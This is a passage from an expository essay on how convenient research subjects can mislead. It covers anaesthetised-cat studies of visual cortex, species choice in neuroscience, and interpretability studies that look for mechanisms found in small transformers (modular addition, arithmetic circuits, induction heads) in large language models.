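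More experiments on N2 would not have exposed the problem, because every N2 worm carries the same change and would have kept giving the same result. Researchers who study planted-behaviour networks, which they train to have a known quirk, have to watch for similar side effects of the training. Worm biologists can now test whether wild worms share a trait found in N2, because they have frozen collections of hundreds of strains from around the world.

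## Did convenient preparations mislead neuroscience?

A preparation is a piece of an animal, or an animal in a restricted state, set up so that an experimenter can measure something. Examples are a squid axon in a dish of seawater and an anaesthetised cat facing a screen. Much of the textbook account of the visual cortex comes from experiments on anaesthetised cats and monkeys, and some neuroscientists now think this method gave a distorted picture.

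That complaint can mean three things. The findings might be false, because an anaesthetised brain does not work like a waking one. They might be true of the cells and animals in the experiments but not of the many others that textbooks apply them to. Or they might be true and fairly stated, but the preparation kept researchers from studying something more important. For the visual cortex, there is little evidence that the findings were false and a good deal of evidence that researchers generalised true ones too far. It is harder to prove that researchers neglected something more important, but there is at least one plausible case.

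### The textbook account of V1

Signals from the eyes pass through a relay deep in the brain, the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), and enter the cortex mainly at the primary visual cortex, or V1. In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single V1 neurons in anaesthetised cats. The cats' eyes could be kept still, so the experimenters knew which part of the screen affected a neuron, called the neuron's receptive field.

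Hubel and Wiesel started with spots of light, which had little effect. As Hubel later told the story, a neuron suddenly fired when they inserted a glass slide into the projector and the slide's edge cast a faint line across the screen. The neuron responded to a line at one angle. They later described simple cells, which respond to a bar or edge at a certain angle and position, and complex cells, which respond to a bar or edge at a certain angle anywhere within a small region.

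Later researchers turned this description into a calculation. For a simple cell, it has two steps:

u(t) = Σ K(x, y, t) · I(x, y, t)

r(t) = α · f(u(t) + θ) + r₀

I is the brightness of the picture at each point over the last fraction of a second, and K is the weight the neuron gives to each point. Their products add up to u. The function f turns negative totals into zero and raises positive ones to some power. The numbers α, θ and r₀ set the size of the response, the threshold and the background rate, and r is the predicted firing rate. Fuller versions also reduce the response when neighbouring neurons are active.

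A filter can respond to a bright bar but not to an evenly lit screen. Suppose a cell covers three vertical strips of the screen, with weights of −1, +2 and −1. A bright bar on the middle strip gives a total of 2, and the cell fires. Light on all three strips gives −1 + 2 − 1 = 0, so with any threshold above zero the cell stays at its background rate.

### Where the 85 percent comes from

In *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?* (2005), Bruno Olshausen and David Field asked how much of V1's activity this account explains. The slides of Olshausen's lecture *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?* set out the reasoning.

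Olshausen and Field began with how researchers found the neurons they recorded. A researcher typically lowers a single electrode through the cortex while moving bars or gratings (patterns of parallel stripes) across a screen, and stops when a neuron responds strongly. They estimated that this method misses 5 to 10 percent of neurons because their spikes are too small to detect, another 5 to 10 percent because they don't respond to the stimulus, and 50 to 60 percent because they fire too rarely. If these groups don't overlap, 20 to 40 percent of neurons are left. Olshausen and Field settled on 40 percent, which they called generous.

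The largest of these figures depends on how firing rates vary between neurons. Olshausen assumed an exponential distribution, with many quiet neurons and a few very active ones. If the average rate is μ, the proportion of neurons that fire below a rate T is 1 − e^(−T/μ). With an average of 4 spikes a second, an experimenter who passes over every neuron slower than 3 spikes a second misses about 53 percent of all neurons. The remaining neurons average 7 spikes a second, so the cortex also looks much more active than it is.

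Researchers had found very sparse firing in several other places, including a song-producing area of the zebra finch's brain. Olshausen also showed Attwell and Laughlin's energy budget, which used the squid's factor of four. If mammalian spikes use less energy than that budget assumed, the brain could sustain somewhat higher firing rates, and electrodes would have missed fewer neurons.

Choosing stimuli is just as hard. A patch of only 8 by 8 pixels with 64 levels of brightness can show 2³⁸⁴ different pictures, more than 10¹⁰⁰, so nobody can test them all. Neurons are also nonlinear, and there is no general method for predicting a nonlinear system's behavior from its responses to a few simple inputs, such as bars and gratings. Those inputs would be enough if neurons were linear, because the response to any picture would then be the sum of the responses to its parts.

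A V1 neuron's response also depends on what surrounds its receptive field. In 1992, James Knierim and David Van Essen placed a short line in the receptive field of V1 neurons and surrounded it with a texture of similar lines. The texture reduced the response by 34 percent on average, even though it lay outside the receptive field. Signals from the LGN arrive in layer 4, but they make up less than 5 percent of its excitatory input. Much of the rest comes from other neurons in the cortex, and a filter applied to the picture leaves that input out.

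Olshausen also argued that researchers building theories have reason to report the cases a theory explains and leave out the failures if they want to tell a good story. He suspected that even the division into simple and complex cells might result from testing neurons with bars of light.

The most direct evidence came from Jonathan Baker, Charles Gray and their colleagues, who recorded from V1 in anaesthetised cats while showing clips of animals, scenery and *The Big Lebowski*. They measured each neuron's weights with a flickering pattern and used them to predict its response to the clips. They adjusted the threshold and the other remaining numbers to fit the response to the same clip, which should have made the equations look more accurate than they were. Most of the correlations between predicted and actual responses were still well below 0.5. A correlation of 0.5 means that the prediction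 accounts for a quarter of the variance in the response.

Olshausen and Field estimate that researchers understand 12 to 16 percent of V1, which leaves about 85 percent not yet understood. They multiply the share of neurons they assume researchers have adequately sampled (40 percent) by the share of the variance in those neurons that the equations explain (30 to 40 percent).

The multiplication assumes that researchers know nothing about the neurons they haven't sampled. If the same equations described those neurons equally well, the share understood would be 30 to 40 percent. The estimate also counts every neuron equally, however little it fires. Under the exponential distribution, the quietest 50 to 60 percent of neurons produce only about 15 to 23 percent of the spikes, though this small share would matter less if each rare spike carried a lot of information, as it may well do. The 85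 percent figure is therefore best read as a rough expression of how few tests the equations had passed outside the conditions that produced them.

Anaesthesia is not one of the five problems on Olshausen's slides, although critics of convenient preparations often mention it. The film recordings came from anaesthetised cats too, so they cannot show whether anaesthesia contributed to the trouble.

### Testing the argument

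Köster and Olshausen (2013), in *Testing our conceptual understanding of V1 function*, tried to avoid searching for responsive neurons. They recorded from anaesthetised cats with a 32-site probe that reached all the layers of V1. They kept every cell that fired more than once a second during a long film, whether or not it seemed to respond to the picture. This gave them 103 cells from five sessions.

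They also showed one 30-second clip 60 times. The average response to half of the showings predicted the response to the other half about as well as any model based on the picture could, so they used this as the ceiling for their models. They then fitted a simple-cell filter, a version for complex cells, and a much more flexible method that can learn almost any smooth relation between pictures and spikes. The flexible method beat the simple filter in 94 of the 103 cells. For most cells, though, all three did only slightly better than chance, and they generally fell far short of the ceiling.

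Köster and Olshausen, using a cutoff they call arbitrary, found that 62 percent of cells in layer 4 responded to the film, compared with 44 percent in the layers above it, 29 percent in layer 5 and 8 percent in layer 6. The standard filters also worked best in the upper and middle layers. An experimenter who stops at the first strong response would therefore oversample the cells that fit the textbook account.

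These results support the claim that sampling was biased, but they don't show how large the bias is. The minimum of one spike a second excluded the quietest cells, which account for most of the supposedly missing 60 percent. The cats' responsiveness also drifted over a few minutes, and about an hour passed between the long film and the repeated clip, so some of the poor predictions may be due to a change in the brain's state.

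Niell and Stryker (2010), in *Modulation of visual responses by behavioral state in mouse visual cortex*, studied the effect of an animal's state directly by fixing the heads of awake mice in place but letting them run on a ball. When a mouse started running, most V1 neurons more than doubled their response to what was on the screen. Their firing without a stimulus and their preferences for particular stimuli did not change. Responses in the LGN did not grow, so the eyes alone could not have caused the increase in V1.

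An experimenter who had studied only anaesthetised mice would have missed this. But Niell and Stryker found that the neurons' tuning in awake mice was similar to what others had measured under anaesthesia, so the experimenter would have been right about what the neurons prefer. In the equations above, running increases α and leaves the weights K roughly unchanged. Robert Wurtz had already recorded from V1 in awake monkeys in 1969 and found receptive fields much like those Hubel and Wiesel had described. These results are the best reason to reject the claim that convenient preparations produced false findings about V1.

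An animal's state can still affect tuning. Beetz (2024), in *A perspective on neuroethology*, describes recordings from monarch butterflies' compass neurons, which respond to the direction the insect is facing. The directions they responded to changed substantially between rest and flight. Beetz still defends experiments on restrained animals, because researchers can often work out a circuit better in them than in the field. But researchers have to check, for each system, which results still hold when the animal moves.

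### Sixty thousand neurons

The Allen Institute in Seattle carried out the largest test of the textbook account. De Vries, Lecoq and colleagues (2019), in *A large-scale standardized physiological survey reveals functional organization*, recorded from nearly 60,000 neurons in V1 and five other visual areas of 243 awake mice. The mice carried a protein that glows when a neuron is active, so the researchers could see cells that a conventional electrode might have missed. Every mouse saw stimuli from the same set, which included gratings, photographs and film clips, and the researchers did not adjust them to suit particular neurons.

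The researchers sorted the neurons by which stimuli they responded to reliably. Most classes responded to some stimuli and not others, and the largest class responded reliably to none. The headline of a Technology Networks news release, *Nine out of ten visual neurons don't work the way we thought*, implies that only about a tenth of the neurons fitted the standard account. In *A Large-scale Standardized Physiological Pipeline Reveals Functional Organization*, a talk on the survey, de Vries (2020) said that researchers had assumed gratings bring out the key features of a neuron's responses, with only fairly minor exceptions. But responses to gratings poorly predicted responses to other stimuli.

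The headline figure of nine in ten and Olshausen and Field's 85 percent measure different things, so the first does not confirm the second. The 85 percent combines a proportion of neurons with a proportion of variance, while the nine in ten counts neurons that fail to fit. The survey also included areas beyond V1, where unresponsive neurons are more common. A neuron that does not respond to any stimulus in the set might respond to something else, or to the mouse's own movements. The glowing protein can also miss single spikes, which would make some neurons look less responsive than they are.

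The Allen Institute could check that last possibility because it had also recorded from the same areas with electrodes. In *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons recorded with two-photon imaging and electrophysiology*, Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2021) compared the two methods under closely matched conditions and found a larger share of responsive neurons with electrodes. Simulating how the protein turns spikes into light did not remove the difference, but leaving out the less active neurons helped remove it. They concluded that the electrode recordings had probably either over-represented active cells or attributed several cells' spikes to one cell. Either would exaggerate how responsive the cortex is, and the first is the bias Olshausen and Field had described.

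A researcher can introduce much the same bias by picking out the components of a neural network with the clearest interpretation and describing the network in terms of them. This can happen even though the researcher can record every component and so has no equivalent of the electrode.

### Too few species?

The Allen survey is also a limited test of Hubel and Wiesel's account because it used mice, while Hubel and Wiesel studied cats and monkeys. Mice have much blurrier vision, and their V1 may work differently. Some of the neurons may therefore have failed to fit because the account does not extend to mice, even if it was right for cats.

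Biologists first overstated how common one arrangement of neurons in V1 is among mammals and then overcorrected, which shows how hard it is to decide the scope of a finding. In cats and many monkeys, neurons that respond more strongly to one eye are grouped in columns that run through the layers of the cortex. Textbooks often present these columns as a basic feature of the mammalian visual cortex, but researchers have failed to find them in some mammals, and for a long time the mouse seemed to lack them too. *A column-like organization for ocular dominance in mouse visual cortex* (Goltstein, Laubender and colleagues, 2025) shows that mice have clusters of neurons in layer 4 that prefer the eye on the same side of the head, and that these clusters extend into the layers above and below.

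Some neuroscientists think the remedy is to study more species. Michael Yartsev, who works on bats, argued in *The emperor's new wardrobe* (2017) that neuroscientists were studying a shrinking range of animals just as new technology was transforming the field. Gilles Laurent, who has studied insects, reptiles and cuttlefish, made a similar case in *On the value of model diversity in neuroscience* (2020). Comparing how distantly related animals solve a problem helps show what the problem requires, because the parts their solutions share are more likely to be necessary, while at least some of the details that differ are specific to one lineage.

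Clark, Hutchinson and Garland (2022), in *The Inverse Krogh Principle*, argue that if biologists always start with a question and then look for the best animal to answer it, a species that is not the best for any question never gets studied. They recommend sometimes starting with the organism and asking what questions it suggests, an approach they call the inverse Krogh principle. For example, a biologist studying the circulation of horseshoe crabs noticed that their blood clots when it meets certain bacterial toxins, and this became the basis of a standard test for contamination. Clark was using hummingbirds to study the effect of long tails on flight when he noticed that the males of one species have oddly shaped tail feathers. Further experiments showed that these feathers make the chirp heard during the male's courtship dive.

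Such stories leave out the biologists who started with an organism and found nothing of wider interest. Clark and colleagues also acknowledge that a researcher may choose a question the organism does not suit, and that agencies rarely fund proposals built around a species. They don't want every species to get equal attention, and regard the two approaches as complementary.

The case for concentrating on a few species rests largely on tools. Researchers have genetic methods for marking, recording and silencing particular kinds of neuron in *Drosophila* and mice, but not in most other animals. *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory* cites these methods and other laboratories' work on mouse cell types as reasons for choosing the mouse. Concentrating on a few species also makes replication easier because, as Flores-Santin and Burggren point out, many laboratories can repeat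 an experiment only if they can all get the animal. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration between neuroscience groups, trained 140 mice on the same task in seven laboratories, which would be hard to do with bats or cuttlefish. It reported in 2021 that once the mice had learned the task, their behaviour did not differ significantly between laboratories.

Tools influence the choice of animal even among researchers committed to variety. Neuroethologists study how nervous systems produce natural behaviour, and many try to follow Krogh's principle. Beetz sorted 2,636 abstracts from their international congresses between 2010 and 2022. Insects accounted for about 37 percent and flies alone for about 10 percent, which Beetz attributes to the genetic tools available for *Drosophila*. Reptiles made up less than 2 percent, although there are about as many reptile species as bird species.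 Reptiles breed slowly, and training them with food rewards takes a long time because they need little food.

Studying a few species intensively and studying a wider range are useful at different stages. The Allen survey could test the textbook account so thoroughly because so many people had already invested in research on the mouse. But another mouse laboratory won't show whether the results hold in cats. Working out a mechanism in detail probably requires spending most of the money on a few species. Comparisons with other animals can be much smaller, provided researchers choose the species for a reason.

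### Place cells in birds

The search for place cells in birds is a good example of choosing a species well. Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, that fire when an animal is in a particular location. Neuroscientists know them best from rats. As a rat crosses a room, different place cells fire one after another, so together they form a kind of map. To find out how old this system is, researchers looked for it in other vertebrates.

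According to Beetz, one group recorded from the hippocampus of quail and found no place cells. Another group chose the tufted titmouse, a songbird that hides food and has to remember where, and found them. That group also recorded from zebra finches, which don't store food, and place cells were harder to find. Beetz presents this as a success for Krogh's principle, since the researchers found the mechanism by studying a species that is exceptionally good at the behaviour.

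Studying the titmouse was a success, and it shows that failing to find something in an ordinary animal can be weak evidence that related animals lack it. If researchers had stopped after the quail, they might have concluded that birds don't have place cells. Comparing the titmouse with the zebra finch is more informative than comparing it with the quail, because the same group recorded from both songbirds. Different groups studied the quail and the titmouse, so differences in their tasks or equipment might explain part of the contrast.

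Researchers could not tell from the titmouse alone how widespread place cells are among birds. Bolker's worry about convenient animals applies here, because the titmouse's hippocampus might be unusual for the same reason its memory is. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) have since reported place cells in flying barn owls, which makes it less likely that only food-storing songbirds have them. Krogh's rule helped researchers find the cells, but they still needed the finch and the owl to learn how broadly the finding applies.

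### One rhythm, many circuits

Even within a species, one animal may be a poor guide to another. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) investigated this in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* by simulating a small circuit in the stomach ganglion of lobsters and crabs. In a living animal, three groups of neurons in the circuit fire repeatedly in a fixed order, driving the muscles that filter food. Biologists can identify the same neurons in every individual, which makes the circuit convenient for comparing animals.

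The researchers built several versions of each neuron, with different amounts of the conductances that Hodgkin and Huxley's method describes. They combined these neurons with synapses of different strengths and simulated more than 20 million versions of the circuit. They compared the timing of each simulated rhythm with recordings from lobsters. About 450,000 versions, or roughly 2 percent, matched the recordings on every measure. Some of these produced almost identical rhythms even though a particular synapse or conductance was weak in one and strong in another.

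Real animals vary in this way too. In 2006, David Schulz, Jean-Marc Goaillard and Eve Marder measured three potassium currents in the same identified neuron from different crabs and found that each current varied two- to fourfold between animals.

Measuring more animals and taking the average does not necessarily help. Suppose a circuit works only if two conductances multiply to about 4. It works in an animal with values of 1 and 4, and in another with 4 and 1. The average of the two animals is 2.5 and 2.5, which multiply to 6.25, so a circuit with those values would fail. Jorge Golowasch and his colleagues found a realistic case in 2002. They simulated many neurons that each fired one spike per burst, averaged their conductances, and got a neuron that fired three spikes per burst.

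The conductances measured in one crab therefore often differ from those in the next, although the rhythm generalises and the relationship between the conductances may too. To find that relationship, biologists have to measure several conductances in the same animal and repeat this in many animals, but it is often more convenient to measure one conductance at a time and pool the results. Separately trained neural networks might also behave alike while computing differently, so a circuit found in one is not enough to show how another works.

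The simulations probably exaggerate how much the circuits of real animals can vary and still work. Prinz and her colleagues checked whether each simulated circuit produced a normal rhythm under one set of conditions, but a crab's circuit also has to keep working when the sea gets warmer or colder. Some simulated circuits that passed the test would presumably fail in a living animal. When experimenters warm crab circuits far enough, the rhythm breaks down in ways that differ from crab to crab. Some differences between individuals may therefore show up only under stress.

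### What the anaesthetised cat could not show

It is hard to show that a preparation led researchers to neglect something, because nobody knows what they would have found with a different one. The quiet neurons in V1 are a weak example because researchers in the 1960s had no good way to record from thousands of neurons at once, so they could not have studied the quiet ones properly.

The case that they neglected the purpose of V1 is stronger. Olshausen complained that theories of V1 described how its neurons respond without explaining what problem the responses solve. People see surfaces and objects in three dimensions, and an account based on bars and gratings does not explain how V1 contributes to this. Turner, Sanchez Giraldo and colleagues still described the understanding of sensory processing as far from complete, especially for natural scenes, in *Stimulus- and goal-oriented frameworks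 for understanding natural vision* (2018).

*What are the functions of primary visual cortex (V1)?* (2026) defends the V1 Saliency Hypothesis, which holds that V1 helps determine where the eyes look next, because the place in a scene that produces the strongest V1 response attracts the gaze. The hypothesis predicts that if one item is shown to the left eye and all the others to the right eye, the single item should attract attention, even though people usually can't tell which eye sees it. Experiments have confirmed this. They have also confirmed that a stronger V1 response to the target of a search tends to come before a faster reaction.

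Anaesthesia keeps a cat's eyes still, which made the preparation useful for mapping receptive fields but prevented experimenters from testing where the animal would look. Wurtz's recordings from awake monkeys show that researchers could have asked this question much earlier, so the choice of preparation probably contributed to the delay but cannot fully explain it. *What are the functions of primary visual cortex (V1)?* also lists predictions from related theories of V1, some of which remain untested, including one about the feedback V1 receives from later visual areas.

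## Mechanisms found in very small networks and looked for in large ones

Some transformers are small enough for a researcher to work out almost everything they compute, so they can serve as Krogh organisms for interpretability. Researchers have looked in networks with billions of weights for some of the mechanisms they found in these small ones, such as adding numbers by turning them into angles, and attention heads that continue a repeated sequence by copying. A mechanism may exist in a large network but differ in its details, or contribute much less to the network's behaviour, so existence, details and importance need separate checks.

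### Adding on a circle

Modular addition adds numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing the sum by some number p. On a clock, where p is 12, three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The network reads two numbers and an equals sign, then scores each of the 113 possible answers. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got all the training pairs right, but it did badly on the test pairs and needed about 10,000 passes through the training data to get nearly all of them right. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

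By the end of training, the network adds two numbers a and b as follows:

1. It converts each number into an angle. At frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/p, which the network represents by its cosine and sine.
2. The attention heads and the MLP (the part of a layer that works on each position separately) combine these values into the cosine and sine of the total angle, 2πk(a + b)/p. This uses identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
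3. For every possible answer c, the network computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). If c is correct, a + b − c is either 0 or p, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the cosine is 1. Every other answer gets a lower value.
4. The network does this at several frequencies at once, and the score for c is a weighted sum of the results.

Suppose p is 7 and the network has to add 5 and 4. The ordinary sum is 9, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. The table shows the score each possible answer would get at frequencies 1 and 2, with equal weights.

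| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Frequency 1 alone picks out the correct answer, but with a lead of only 0.38 over the nearest wrong answers. Adding frequency 2 increases the lead to 1.60, because the wrong answers that score highest at one frequency score poorly at the other. With p = 113, frequency 1 alone would give the nearest wrong answers a score of 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer, so a tiny error elsewhere in the network could change the result.

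Nanda and colleagues tested their explanation of the network more completely than most biologists can test theirs. The network relied on five frequencies, and a weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95 percent of the variance in its scores. Removing any one of these frequencies from the scores significantly raised the network's loss (the measure of error that training reduces), while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 percent. The researchers also replaced 433 of the MLP's 512 neurons, its individual units, with simple formulas in sines and cosines, and the network's accuracy did not change.

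Knowing the algorithm also let them explain the delay. The network first memorised the training pairs. Over the next 8,000 passes or so, it gradually formed the circuit for adding angles, while its accuracy on new pairs stayed low. That accuracy jumped only after weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, began to remove the memorised answers.

Nanda and colleagues found broadly the same algorithm in networks with more layers and with other values of p. But they warned that larger networks use more and larger circuits to do much harder tasks, and that their analysis took a lot of manual work.

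### A different way to do the same sum

Other researchers soon found that the algorithm could change even when the task stayed the same. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with attention fixed to be the same for every input. Both kinds usually placed the numbers around circles, but each kind combined them differently.

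The networks with ordinary attention could use the algorithm Nanda and colleagues had described, which Zhong and colleagues called the Clock. It has to multiply the cosines and sines of the two inputs, which ordinary attention makes possible. The networks with fixed attention learned another algorithm, the Pizza, which needs only absolute values.

The Pizza finds the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. If several pairs have the same sum modulo p, all their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the direction of the midpoint, much as one could name a slice of pizza from the position of an olive on it. The score for answer c at frequency k is:

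|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first depends on how far apart the two inputs are on the circle. With p = 7 and k = 1, it is 0.90 for 5 and 4 but only 0.22 for 5 and 2. The correct answer still scores highest for 5 and 2, but by a much smaller margin, because the numbers are almost opposite each other and their midpoint is close to the centre. Networks make up for this by using several circles. In the Pizza network that the researchers examined most closely, a single circle gave the right answer for only about a third of pairs.

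The extra factor lets researchers tell the algorithms apart without following every step. In that network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in the scores from a single circle, and the Clock formula explained about 75 percent. In a network with ordinary attention, the scores did not depend on the difference between the inputs in this way.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention between fixed and ordinary. As attention strength increased, the algorithm they learned switched sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Many networks used neither algorithm. Among networks that learned the task perfectly, only 34 percent of those with one layer placed the numbers on clear circles, as did between 6 and 12 percent of those with two to four layers. These figures include networks with weakened attention,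 so they don't show how common circles are in ordinary transformers. Still, a researcher who had studied one network could not safely predict the algorithm in a slightly different one.

How serious this is depends on how much detail a researcher hopes to carry over. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem shows how to identify a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. Similarly, each frequency rules out some of the answers, and together they leave only one. If this is right, the small networks share a general strategy but carry it out in different steps. A researcher still needs to know those steps to predict what an intervention on a particular component will do.

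### Circles in language networks

Language networks learn arithmetic from ordinary text, along with everything else, and their sums don't wrap around to zero at a prime number. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) examined three of them, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with six to eight billion weights. On sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, Llama got 98 percent right and the other two about 80 percent.

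All three networks represented a number by its position along a line and on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The numbers 36 and 46 are at the same point on the circle of period 10 because they have the same last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this combination a generalised helix, since a line and a single circle would make an ordinary helix.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers gave the model a sum and then changed the first number. They replaced the activations for the changed number with a helix reconstruction of the original number's activations, and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. At the best layer it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they restored the full original activations. A reconstruction from a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. So the helix preserved most of the information about the number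 that the network needed.

When GPT-J adds two numbers, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14 of its 28, carry the numbers to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and most of the later MLPs turn it into an answer. Replacing the inputs to the most important neurons with formulas based on the helix preserved about 75 percent of the performance.

Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the networks use the Clock. Their evidence for circles is strong, but their evidence for the Clock is weaker, because the Pizza also starts with numbers on a circle and ends with a representation of their sum. The two algorithms differ in how they get from the circle to the sum, and Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that they could not isolate this step. Steel's procedure would call for a comparison there. Zhong and colleagues' test might help, since the Pizza's scores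 should depend on the difference between the two inputs.

The periods also differ from those in the small network. Nanda and colleagues' five frequencies have no special connection with decimal notation, whereas periods of 2, 5 and 10 do. Kantamneni and Tegmark included a period of 100 partly because they expected a network trained on decimal numbers to use it. Similarly, the form of Hodgkin and Huxley's equations for the squid axon carried over to other cells, but the numbers had to change.

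The helix worked less well outside addition and subtraction. When the task was dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 or solving a simple equation, it restored the answer less well than a general statistical summary of the activations with the same number of dimensions. The networks may therefore also represent numbers in other ways.

### Many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already given a different account of much the same networks in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They concluded that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 perform the four basic arithmetic operations by combining many simple rules, a "bag of heuristics", instead of following one algorithm.

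Individual neurons in the middle and late MLPs implement each rule. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when one of the inputs is even or falls within a certain range. Many of these neurons each raise the score of 158 slightly, and no single neuron determines the answer.

About 200 neurons in each of these layers were enough for Llama 3 8B to answer correctly, and 91 percent of them fitted at least one of the researchers' types of rule. When Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points (from 95 percent) on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. Disabling the neurons whose rules matched a particular problem also harmed performance on it far more than disabling the same number of neurons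 whose rules did not match.

On average, more neurons matched the problems the network got wrong than the problems it got right, although the researchers had expected that it might make mistakes when too few rules covered a problem. The neurons gave the correct answer less support on the problems it got wrong, which helps explain why the network is unreliable, but the difference was small.

The two accounts conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. A neuron that responds to even numbers follows a rule, but its response also repeats with a period of 2, so one could describe it with a circle. Nikankin and colleagues accept that language networks use periodic features and regard them as part of a more complicated mechanism. The accounts still differ on how the neurons work together. A network using the Clock would combine any two numbers by the same method, whereas a bag of rules could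 work well for some pairs and badly for others. Until someone isolates the step that produces the sum, the evidence for circles is compatible with either account.

Both accounts also depend on which descriptions the researchers tried. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves. Nikankin and colleagues defined their types of rule by looking at the neurons' responses, and they acknowledge that this builds human ideas into the result. Both teams also studied networks that treat a number such as 226 as a single token. A network that reads each digit separately has to combine the digits, and may add differently.

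Pythia-6.9B does not seem to have memorised first and generalised later, as the small network did. Nikankin and colleagues examined copies of the model saved during training. The rules already explained most of the arithmetic in the earliest copy that could do it well, and the final set of rules developed gradually from there. However, that copy came after 23,000 training steps, so the network may have relied on something else before then.

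### Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model made by their employer, Anthropic. They approximated the model's activations with a large set of features, which are patterns of activity that are easier to interpret than neurons, and traced how the features affect one another. They then intervened on the features to check the results.

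For 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues found two paths that work in parallel. One estimates the size of the sum. The other finds its last digit, using a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 and that favours answers ending in 5. Together the paths give 95. They compare such features to entries in a lookup table. The same feature was active when the network had to work out the year of a citation or fill in a value in a spreadsheet, so it was not tied to problems written as sums.

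Finding the last digit of a sum is addition modulo 10, so a large commercial network performs a version of the small network's task as part of ordinary addition. But the large network is described as looking up 6 and 9 in a table, whereas the small one adds two angles. The method may have influenced this description, since breaking activations into separate features can make a smooth circle look like a list of points. The small network was a good guide to one part of the problem that large networks solve, and probably to how they represent numbers, but not yet to how they combine them.

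### From two layers to in-context learning

Induction heads have a longer record of this kind. An induction head is an attention head that continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Suppose a text contains "Anna Kovacs" and later "Anna" again, with each name a single token. At the second "Anna", the head attends to the token that followed the first and raises the probability of "Kovacs".

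This takes two steps. A head selects which earlier positions to draw on by comparing the current position with the contents of each. The position of "Kovacs" initially contains nothing about "Anna", so the comparison would not pick it out. First, a head in an earlier layer copies into each position the identity of the token just before it. The induction head at the second "Anna" can then select the position whose previous token was "Anna", which is the position of "Kovacs".

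The circuit needs at least two layers because the second head relies on what the first has copied. According to the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, Chris Olah of Anthropic first noticed the pattern in a two-layer network. He and his colleagues were studying transformers with attention heads but no MLPs, which made it much easier to work out how one head affects another.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) soon made a much broader claim in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large transformers. In-context learning is a network's ability to make better predictions by using the text it has been given, without changing its weights. Olsson and colleagues measured it by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th. The more a network benefits from the extra context, the larger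 the difference.

In small networks without MLPs, induction heads appeared at about the point in training when this measure improved, and removing the heads made it worse. For large networks, the evidence was mostly correlational. Olsson and colleagues also argued that the heads might do more than literal copying, for example by matching a passage with an earlier one that is similar but not identical.

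*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* reports that removing most of the other attention heads appeared to increase in-context learning. This is probably because some tokens can be predicted both from general knowledge of language and from the earlier text. If an intervention damages the general knowledge, the earlier text makes a bigger difference, so the measure of in-context learning rises even though the network has got worse.

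### Heads that carry a task

Many researchers instead use "in-context learning" to mean a network's ability to pick up a task from a few examples. Given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:", a capable network continues with "Lima". Literal copying cannot produce this answer because "Lima" does not appear in the examples.

Two groups independently found another mechanism that could do this. When a network reads such examples, certain attention heads produce activations that represent the task, in this case naming a capital. When researchers add these activations to the network as it processes a prompt without useful examples, it often performs the task anyway. They call the added activations a function vector, and the heads that supply it function-vector heads.

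Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in twelve language networks with 70 million to 7 billion weights. To find induction heads, they gave each network a random 50-token sequence twice in a row and measured how strongly each head attended from a token in the second copy to the token that had followed it in the first. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a set of examples so that they no longer revealed the task. They then replaced one head's activation with its average from correct examples and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

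When the top 2 percent of heads on each measure were counted as the induction heads and the function-vector heads, seven of the networks had no head in both groups, and the others had an overlap of between 5 and 15 percent. But function-vector heads typically scored higher on the induction measure than 90 to 95 percent of all heads, and induction heads typically scored just as high on the function-vector measure.

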